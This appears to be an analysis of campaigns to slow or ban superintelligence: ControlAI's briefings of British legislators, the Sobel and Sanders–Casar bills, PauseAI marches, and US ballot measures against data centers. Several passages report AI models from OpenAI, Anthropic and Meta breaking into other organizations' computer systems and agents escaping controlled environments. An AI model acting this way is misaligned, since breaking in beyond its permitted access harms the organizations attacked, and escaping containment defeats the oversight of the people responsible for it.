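ControlAI's website has a tool that helps people write to their legislators. lgonza and the co-author report that ControlAI's mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British, and that the British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. They estimate that these emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By contrast, there were 125 signatories from 160 meetings, or about three for every four meetings.

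That comparison overstates the effect of the meetings, because some legislators signed without one. The post gives a success rate of 48.5% for meetings with legislators who did not already support the campaign. If all 160 meetings were of that kind, they produced about 78 signatures. That leaves about 47 that came about in other ways, and emails from constituents account for only 5 to 10 of those. Some of the remaining signatories may have replied to ControlAI's own messages or followed a colleague's example.

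The estimate for emails is much less certain than the count of signatures. The data come from ControlAI's reports and staff, and ControlAI can't easily tell why an MP who has heard from constituents decides to sign. The count of 10,000 emails may also be too low, since it is only about 6% of the more than 160,000 messages that Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says were sent to American and British legislators. If the British share were a quarter, as it is on the mailing list, each signature would have taken 4,000 to 8,000 emails. But an American can write to three members of Congress, which may explain much of the gap.

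Emails from constituents can also reach fewer legislators than briefings can, because peers have no constituents. About half of the 93 signatories at Westminster were peers. If all 5 to 10 signatories credited to emails were MPs, they made up 11% to 22% of the MPs who had signed, compared with 4% to 8% of the whole list.

More importantly, an email can lead to a meeting. García Martínez says constituents' messages made the issue more salient to MPs and helped them engage with it. An MP might ignore two invitations from ControlAI, receive 15 emails from constituents (roughly what each MP would get if 10,000 were spread evenly over 650 MPs), accept the third invitation and sign at the end of the meeting. ControlAI would count that as a success for the briefing, even if the emails had prompted the MP to accept. Use of the email tool grew mainly in the second half of 2025, when signatures were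 also coming in fastest. But the list of supporters and news coverage of AI were also growing then, so we can't tell from the timing how much the emails contributed.

The success rate of the meetings has a different problem because legislators chose whether to attend. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed about 59 MPs or their staff, covering 9% of the Commons. MPs who set aside 45 minutes for a group that warns about extinction were probably more open to persuasion than the other 91%. Subscribers emailed their own MPs, including some who would never have agreed to a meeting.

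The two methods look more alike when measured in hours. About three of ControlAI's staff worked on the British Parliament. At 150 hours a month each, they put in 7,200 hours over 16 months. The time volunteers spent is unknown, so the table uses an assumed five minutes per email.

| | Briefings | Constituents' emails |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 160 meetings | 10,000 emails |
| Signatories credited | About 78 | 5 to 10 |
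| Needed for each signatory | About 2 meetings | 1,000 to 2,000 emails |
| Time for each signatory | About 92 hours of staff time | 83 to 167 hours of volunteers' time |

If an hour of staff time costs £40 with overheads, a signature from a briefing costs about £3,700. The volunteers' hours cost ControlAI nothing, but it had to find 50,000 British subscribers and build the tool. Without knowing what that cost, we can't say which method is cheaper. ControlAI can hire another adviser if it has the money, but it can't simply choose to have more volunteers.

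ControlAI could measure what emails add with a simple experiment like the ones in American state legislatures. It would randomly choose half of the MPs it had not yet approached, ask subscribers in their constituencies to email them, and then send the same invitation to the MPs in both halves.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to cover a range of methods, sizes and political conditions. They recorded how many people each campaign had signed up, how quickly and with how many staff, and what advantages it had at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

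The authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. Their data is still useful, partly because it doesn't entirely support the paper's conclusion. The last two columns below are calculated from that data and the number of staff who worked on Parliament.

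| Campaign | Main method | Signatories | Duration | Per month | Per year of one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Briefings | 125 legislators | 16 months | 7.8 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | Pressure from constituents | 246 legislators | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | 17 to 29 |
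| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | Mass letter-writing and a coalition | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |

The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, gained more signatures a month than ControlAI, and all of them were from MPs. The People's Pledge also won over MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, which had only about 46 after 16 months. Zero Hour relied on pressure from constituents and may have needed no more staff time per signature than ControlAI, though its staffing figures are rough.

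The authors reply that the other campaigns had easier subjects. Voters and politicians had been arguing about the EU for decades, and Parliament had already adopted a target for greenhouse gas emissions when Zero Hour began. In 2024, few legislators had heard of superintelligence. This difference is a good reason to be impressed by ControlAI's 125. But the campaigns also asked for different things. MPs joined the Big Ask by adding their names to an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little.

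The Big Ask is the most important comparison for mass campaigns. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The campaign also had a coalition of more than 100 organizations and an issue the public already knew about, so the letters don't fully explain the result. But it generated far more mail than ControlAI's 10,000 emails, which are therefore a poor guide to what a very large campaign could do.

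### What Parliament did with the issue

Signatures matter to ControlAI because they might lead to a law, which is a different result from getting legislators to discuss superintelligence or endorse a statement on it. Legislators are clearly discussing the subject more. In December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can't pass laws, and in January 2026 superintelligence came up in two Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium on developing it.

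ControlAI says its work led to the January debates, and it had been briefing peers for more than a year. But it was not the only group involved. The MP who opened the December debate thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, for helping him prepare, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025). García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualized deepfake images, which made some legislators ask whether existing law was good enough.

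The government was noncommittal. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, wrote in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about it. In the Lords the following month, the government said that the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, was helping it assess new risks (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

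In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required a report on the possible causes of such an emergency, and the report would have had to consider superintelligence. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch," according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

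### Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence

On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written a draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The draft let Sobel present a full proposal without the support of a government department.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Because officials would have to judge what a system could do before it was finished, the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors," meaning resources that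 could help someone build superintelligence.

In a letter on September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement (Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter was a stronger endorsement than the campaign statement because it supported an actual ban.

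ControlAI published the letter, and its meetings probably helped produce it. But the bill and letter also followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Some legislators who had turned down the campaign a year earlier may have signed the letter because of this news. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British bill and its American counterpart to growing fear that powerful systems could escape human control.

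The government said the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Without government support, the bill had little chance of passing. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill no priority when the Commons schedules debates.

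The bill's next stage was a second reading, the first full debate on its principles, scheduled for November 13. It isn't clear what happened that day, but there is no sign that the bill advanced. Low-priority bills usually get no debate, and a single MP can stop one from advancing without debate by shouting "Object." MPs blocked Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill this way in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), even though its campaign had about twice as many supporters as ControlAI. The bills from individual MPs that do pass tend to be modest. Only four had become law in that session of Parliament by January 2026, two of them about dogs and other animals (Parallel Parliament, *Private Members' Bills*, 2026).

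### Access to ministers

ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, legislators who aren't ministers or party spokespeople. Backbenchers are easier to meet, but the government controls most of the Commons' time and usually has a majority. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with industry or other supporters of AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, companies outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

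This is a plausible reason why the signatures haven't produced a law, but the government also had its own reasons to go slowly, including wanting AI to help the economy grow. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government's spokesperson pointed to a planned "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute. Before the election, Labour had promised a bill on the most powerful models. It had still not appeared by September, when Parliament's human rights committee called for a new AI law.

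### Burnham's change of emphasis

The government's tone had changed by November 30. Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The compact's four guardrails would cover human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts and public benefit (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

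The letter in September had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI, and he now planned to. ControlAI and its supporters may have helped bring that idea to his attention. But Burnham cited a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and his talks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A cyberattack that used AI tools had also just forced the government's welfare department to take some services offline, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The warning, the talks and the cyberattack are enough to explain his statement without the letter.

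None of the four guardrails is a ban on superintelligence. The 125 legislators had asked for binding duties on developers in British law, which an international compact wouldn't create by itself. The compact also needs the agreement of other G20 members, including the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

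## Petitions and protests for a pause or a ban

ControlAI argues for a ban on superintelligence mostly in private meetings. Since 2023, other campaigns have used open letters and street protests to call for AI development to slow or stop. The letters collected tens of thousands of signatures, but the largest marches have drawn a few hundred people. By December 2026, neither the American nor the British government had adopted a pause or a ban.

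### Two open letters

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No major lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's existing plans and thought the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments acted within the year but did not pause development. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November. The letter may have made officials more willing to discuss the subject,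 but so may the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

The institute's second letter, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence with no fixed time limit. Hunt writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the signatories wanted it to last until there was scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that they included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The range of signatories may have mattered more than their number, because a legislator from either party could cite someone the party's voters trusted.

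Within a year, legislators in London and Washington had proposed bills to ban superintelligence. The letter may have given them a ready-made demand. Hunt, a former Labour minister who sits in the House of Lords, cited it in February 2026 when he urged Britain to seek an international moratorium. But ControlAI was also briefing British legislators and, by Miotti's account, sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, so we can't tell how much the signatures added.

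### Marches of a few hundred people

In 2023, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to pause the development of advanced AI. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that May, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes). Fournes now runs the organization. A year later, *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in 13 countries. But the British branch had still never drawn 50 people when its director, Joseph Miller, began organizing it nearly full time, according to his *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026).

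The London march of late February 2026 was much larger. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. PauseAI organized the march with a new group, Pull the Plug, which counted 500 people over the whole day. The marchers wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause.

Attendance estimates for the largest American march, in San Francisco on July 11, vary by a factor of two. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people and rf-news' *San Francisco* about 350, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* used the San Francisco Chronicle's lower figure. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, led the march. His group, Stop the AI Race, asks the head of every major lab to commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same.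 Because no company would have to stop alone, the commitment is easier to make but may never have any effect.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, came close to making that promise in January 2026, when he said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. The 2026 marches came later, so they can't be the reason. Trazzi's 2025 hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office could have influenced him, but he made the statement in answer to a journalist's question.

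PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behavior rests on its August 2025 open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. More than 60 British politicians signed it. TIME's article about the letter established that the company had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The order of events fits PauseAI's account, but Google may have planned to share the newer model anyway. If the letter influenced Google, it did so more through politicians and press coverage than through mass participation.

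The British branch also lobbies directly. It proposed the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, and Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of its amendments to the cybersecurity bill. A film screening in Parliament drew only two MPs, one peer and four or five staff members.

These groups spend little. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 worldwide in three years, and its British branch costs about £100,000 a year. PauseAI US, a separate organization, budgeted just under $300,000 a year, nearly nine-tenths of it for salaries, according to Elmore's *AMA PauseAI US needs money*. Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's spending at $17 million in 2024, about 85 times PauseAI's yearly average. The small crowds are therefore weak evidence of how many people a well-funded movement could bring out.

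### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that violated the act.

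What the ban would cover depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A summary relayed in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also includes AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This broader definition could apply to systems much closer to today's.

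Sanders' office justified the bill with the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' computer systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In early September, ten House members from both parties also responded to the incidents, asking their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They did not ask for a ban.

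Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats did win both, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, find 60 votes in the Senate and overcome a likely veto.

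### What came first in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, warnings from AI company employees and the marches all happened within a few months, so their order is useful evidence. OpenAI's incident report dates the break-in to July 11–13. Miotti writes that the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction three days before British legislators published their letter to Prime Minister Burnham, which puts the warning on September 8. MeriTalk says Sanders introduced the American bill on September 3, while the Los Angeles Times describes its unveiling on September 23. Perrigo was already reporting an American bill on September 8, so the sponsors probably announced it first and released the details later.

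| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis says he would support a pause if others joined | Company leader |
| Late February | About 300 people march in London | Campaigners |
| March | Nearly 200 people march in San Francisco, by Trazzi's count | Campaigners |
| By June | Anthropic says the world should have the option of slowing or pausing | Company |
| July 11 | Between 200 and 400 people march in San Francisco | Campaigners |
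| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | AI agents |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models | Companies |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill, by the earlier date | Legislators |
| September 8 | Coxon gives his warning; Alex Sobel introduces his bill in Britain | Insider; legislator |
| September 11 | More than 70 British legislators back Sobel's bill | Legislators |
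| September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower AI development; Altman and Musk agree | Company leaders |
| September 17 | Dozens of people march in San Francisco | Campaigners |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the details of their bill | Legislators |
| September 29 | Six company heads sign a voluntary accord with Trump | White House and companies |
| November 14 | About 150 people rally in San Francisco | Campaigners |
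| November 21 | Hundreds of people march in London | Campaigners |

The July march can't have been a reaction to the break-in, which was not yet public. News of the break-in doesn't seem to have brought bigger crowds to San Francisco afterward. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”* reported only dozens of marchers there nine days after Coxon's warning, though that was a Thursday. In November, the crowd of about 150 wanted a treaty between the United States and China. Organizers had announced rallies in about 20 cities for the same campaign, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, so total turnout may have been higher than in July.

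Growth in London is harder to judge. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* links the November march to the summer's incidents. But both it and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) report only "hundreds" of people, which could mean anything from no growth since February to a tripling.

The incidents and the insiders' actions explain why legislators acted in September much better than the marches do. The bills followed the disclosures by about six weeks, and the British letter followed Coxon's resignation by three days. Employees of AI companies also published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier." Insiders and campaigners had some connection, since the marchers of September 17 urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, but Coxon had already left by then. The earlier campaigns more plausibly influenced what legislators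 asked for than their decision to act.

The White House accepted neither a pause nor a ban. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, although he seemed to use the word as a new name for AI. A week later, he and the company heads signed their accord. Because it is voluntary, it is closer to the companies' own calls to slow down than to the marchers' demands. Miotti had already argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. By his standard, the executives' change of tone was not a victory, and it could weaken the case for a ban if it reassures legislators.

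### Whether briefings need a movement behind them

People who want AI slowed disagree about whether protests help. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a politician can believe everything in a briefing and still do nothing, because no voters will reward her for acting. Their main evidence is a comment by Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told them at a PauseAI conference that she agreed but asked for more public support. Such a request can be a polite way of saying no, and Bricmont is only one politician, speaking to the event's organizers.

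ControlAI's briefings in Britain won many signatures but no law, which is consistent with da Rui and Fournes' argument. Commenters on their post offered other examples. An Australian volunteer recalled a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI. Another commenter wrote that a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania was enough to get an offer of a meeting, which suggests that a few constituents may be able to gain access to politicians without a mass movement.

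The best counterexample came from a commenter at CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, who pointed out that the American government had banned Anthropic's Fable model without visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that officials sometimes act on their own, but replied that a president can undo such a ban as quickly as he imposed it, whereas a treaty restraining a powerful industry needs lasting support. The disagreement is therefore partly about which decision the campaign seeks.

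Critics also worry that a large movement would be easy to take over. One commenter relayed an argument for quiet diplomacy that cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American railroad regulator, as an example of how an industry can capture the institution meant to control it. Another replied that this is a reason to fear badly designed regulators, whether crowds or lobbyists push for them. Marches could also push political parties to take sides, which PauseAI tries to avoid by staying nonpartisan.

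A protest group can also lose credibility with people it needs. The CeSIA commenter thought PauseAI had a poor reputation, because the Future of Life Institute had attracted far more support for a similar demand. Fournes attributed the gap to their different budgets, but also said that Bengio deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position, which partly supports the commenter's view. Dave Kasten, another commenter, complained that personal attacks by Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, made it hard for other safety advocates to work with her group. One of her employees defended challenging people who join AI companies. These disputes are mostly between advocates, so they don't show how officials see the protesters.

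The worry about a weak message has better evidence behind it. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* warns that a coalition of everyone who dislikes AI will end up fighting over things like image generators, which have little to do with extinction. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who joined the February march because of AI's present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord." A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that the organizers had agreed on the demand beforehand, that nobody at the discussion afterward seemed to change their mind, and that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

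*Go Mobilize* examines Europe's successful protests against genetically modified crops for lessons. It considers the comparison most useful for a temporary moratorium by the United States alone, which controls much of the hardware needed for AI. PauseAI explicitly rejects a unilateral pause, so even a close parallel would support a different policy from the one PauseAI wants.

Radical groups could help moderate ones by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous. *most people aren't gonna think PauseAI is anti-tech in general* raises the fear that AI companies will pay for news coverage linking peaceful protesters to vandals. Earlier protests at OpenAI's headquarters had led to arrests, but the July march passed without confrontation, and rf-news reports that police closed streets for it. These events don't show whether moderate groups gained or lost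 access to officials. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards, and a loud campaign for a ban could still help moderate groups by making those standards look like the compromise.

### One estimate, worked through

Donors to these groups have mostly relied on judgment. *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025), for example, concludes that peaceful protests "probably help." The most explicit numbers come from an exchange under Miller's post. Miller had described a hopeful scenario in which protests keep doubling every seven months, an AI catastrophe alarms the public, a million people march in London, and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause.

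A commenter, apparently Trazzi, gave the three main steps chances of 50%, 10% and 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. He also pointed out how much of the crowd would have to turn out because of the catastrophe. If the number of marchers starts at 300 in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 10,000 by February 2029 and a million only in late 2032. By that trend, London's November march should have drawn about 700 people. Miller agreed that the seven-month figure was rough.

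Miller mainly objected that the steps are not independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after a catastrophe and a huge march. He also put the chance of the catastrophe at 30%. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if the last one is the chance of a response once all the earlier steps have happened, but 10% then looks low.

The result also has to reflect that PauseAI would continue in some form without new funding, and that talks Britain opens might not lead to a treaty. The table's percentages for these two factors, its hopeful figure for the government's response and its three-year period are invented for illustration.

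| Step | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Protests keep doubling | 50% | 50% |
| A catastrophe alarms the public | 10% | 30% |
| The government then opens talks | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of the whole scenario | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of that chance due to the funding | 10% | 30% |
| Talks produce a treaty that would not otherwise exist | 5% | 10% |
| Added chance of a treaty | 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 440 |
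| Cost per expected treaty, at £100,000 a year for three years | £12 billion | About £130 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 90, although a reasonable person could defend every number in them. Supporters can find the case convincing with either estimate, because even £12 billion would be cheap for a treaty that prevented human extinction. However, the calculation leaves out the chance that protests do harm. If they had a 1 in 40,000 chance of ruining a treaty that would otherwise have happened, perhaps by turning a pause into a party issue, the expected benefit in the cautious column would fall to zero, and nobody can measure the risk of a backlash that precisely.

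## Local campaigns and ballot measures against data centers

In March 2026, campaigners in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 24,053 signatures against a county plan to zone land for data centers. They needed 15,611 to force a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. By comparison, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco that month for a pause in AI development. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Most of these votes made law directly, without going through legislators, though voters were more concerned about electricity bills and land than about AI.

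### From a planning notice to a petition

A local campaign usually starts when residents learn from a planning notice or a newspaper that a developer wants to build a data center nearby. The developer often needs the town to rezone land or grant a tax break, so residents form a group and go to the council meetings where officials will decide. They may ask the council to refuse the project, or to adopt a moratorium on data center construction while it writes new rules. Many local governments agree. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the November vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), about six times the number of measures on Ohio ballots that day.

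If the council rejects residents' objections, they can petition for a vote. An initiative proposes a new rule, while a referendum lets voters overturn a decision that officials have already made (MultiState, 2026). In February, Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures for a referendum and filed 1,529. In November, at least 79% of voters chose to reverse each rezoning.

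Petitions can fail for reasons unrelated to their popularity. Ballotpedia's list includes Marana, Arizona, where the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked a legal description of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed its data center ordinance instead of putting it to a public vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting.

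### Upper Sandusky, Ohio

In June 2026, Smartland Energy proposed a gas power plant in Upper Sandusky, which has fewer than 7,000 residents. The plant would sell electricity to a data center next door. Smartland said it would not build or run the data center, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Angela Huffman, who farms about 10 miles away, helped organize opposition to the plan. She leads Farm Action, a national group that opposes corporate concentration in agriculture. Most of the detail below comes from her account in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

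| Date in 2026 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Smartland proposes the project, worth about $900 million | Residents fill public meetings and challenge the approval process |
| Later | Smartland withdraws its zoning request | Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide group, draft a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts |
| August 3 | Residents submit 301 signatures | Officials accept 192; the city charter requires 212 |
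| August 5 | Residents submit 50 more, hours before the deadline | Officials accept 37, for a total of 229 |
| November 3 | The city votes | Nearly 77% support the ban |

Officials had first told the residents that 155 signatures would be enough. On August 4, the proposed ban was still 20 signatures short of reaching the ballot. More than three-quarters of voters later approved it, but their support alone would not have brought it to a vote, which depended on a few people going back out to collect more signatures.

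It is less clear that the campaign stopped the project. Smartland withdrew its zoning request before the vote, and Huffman credits the residents. But the company had only a potential customer for its electricity, so the plan might have failed anyway. After the vote, Smartland said it respected the democratic process and would take time to evaluate the outcome, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The ban mainly affects future data center proposals.

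### What the 41 measures did

The best count of ballot measures on data centers comes from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by what they would do.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Passed |
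| Partial ban, often only on large data centers | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium on data center development | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Failed |
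| Rezoning, permitted use or agreement with a developer | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 | Failed |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so they only told officials what residents thought. Many of the others apply only to data centers above a certain size, most often 25 megawatts of electricity demand. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says this limit roughly separates ordinary data centers from the huge campuses that companies build for AI, though critics dispute whether it has a sound technical basis. Some Kansas voters instead banned, for ten years, centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

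News reports gave other totals. Including six towns that had voted earlier in 2026, all for limits, Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided that year and 46 won. *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (Fox News, 2026) used those figures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, reported that 44 of 47 had passed. A tally relayed by WOWO explains that number, with 44 places voting against data centers, one in favor and two still counting. The consulting firm Redbud counted 45 measures for November 3 alone, probably because it defined a data center measure differently. All these counts agree on a single defeat, except where votes were still outstanding.

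Slade and colleagues also say that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast favored restrictions. The voters were a small and unusual group, about a third as many people as live in one congressional district, and most lived where somebody had proposed a data center or had organized against one. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data center construction in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The 11 bans on Ohio ballots won an average of about 73%. Part of the gap must come from poll respondents who had no opinion, but voters in towns with active disputes over data centers were probably also more opposed than people in the rest of the state.

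### The exception in North Dakota

Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people near Fargo, was the only place where the industry's side won. Its council approved a $3 billion AI campus for Applied Digital in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of it, and construction began that month. The group Voices of Harwood then proposed a measure for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects. It needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. But in November, 325 of 430 voters rejected the measure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026).

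The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure. The chamber claimed it would cost taxpayers at least $300,000, and the mayor expected the data center to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028. A councilman warned that Applied Digital might take its site out of the town limits if the measure passed. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, also blamed the wording on the ballot. *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*, by Thornton and Ford, quotes him as saying that "even I would've voted no."

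The most important difference from Upper Sandusky is that construction had already begun in Harwood. Voters there could no longer keep the data center out, but they could lose the tax revenue from it. In a town where construction hasn't started, voters who pass a ban give up only promised revenue.

### Polls and party loyalty

As in polls on the pace of AI, results depend partly on whether pollsters offer a middle answer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed, the same share that Slade and colleagues report from a Gallup poll in March. By September, 72% of voters told Quinnipiac they would oppose a data center in their community. A year earlier, 44% of Americans would have welcomed one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The questions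 differ, but opposition has probably grown.

Most Republicans oppose data centers, though by a smaller majority than Democrats. Annenberg's summer figures were 54% and 69%, according to Trish (2026) in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. A ballot measure lets Republicans vote against a data center without voting against their party. In Boulder City, Nevada, where registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one, nearly 71% voted against allowing data centers on city land. The same voters comfortably re-elected a mayor who was open to one (Heath, in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*).

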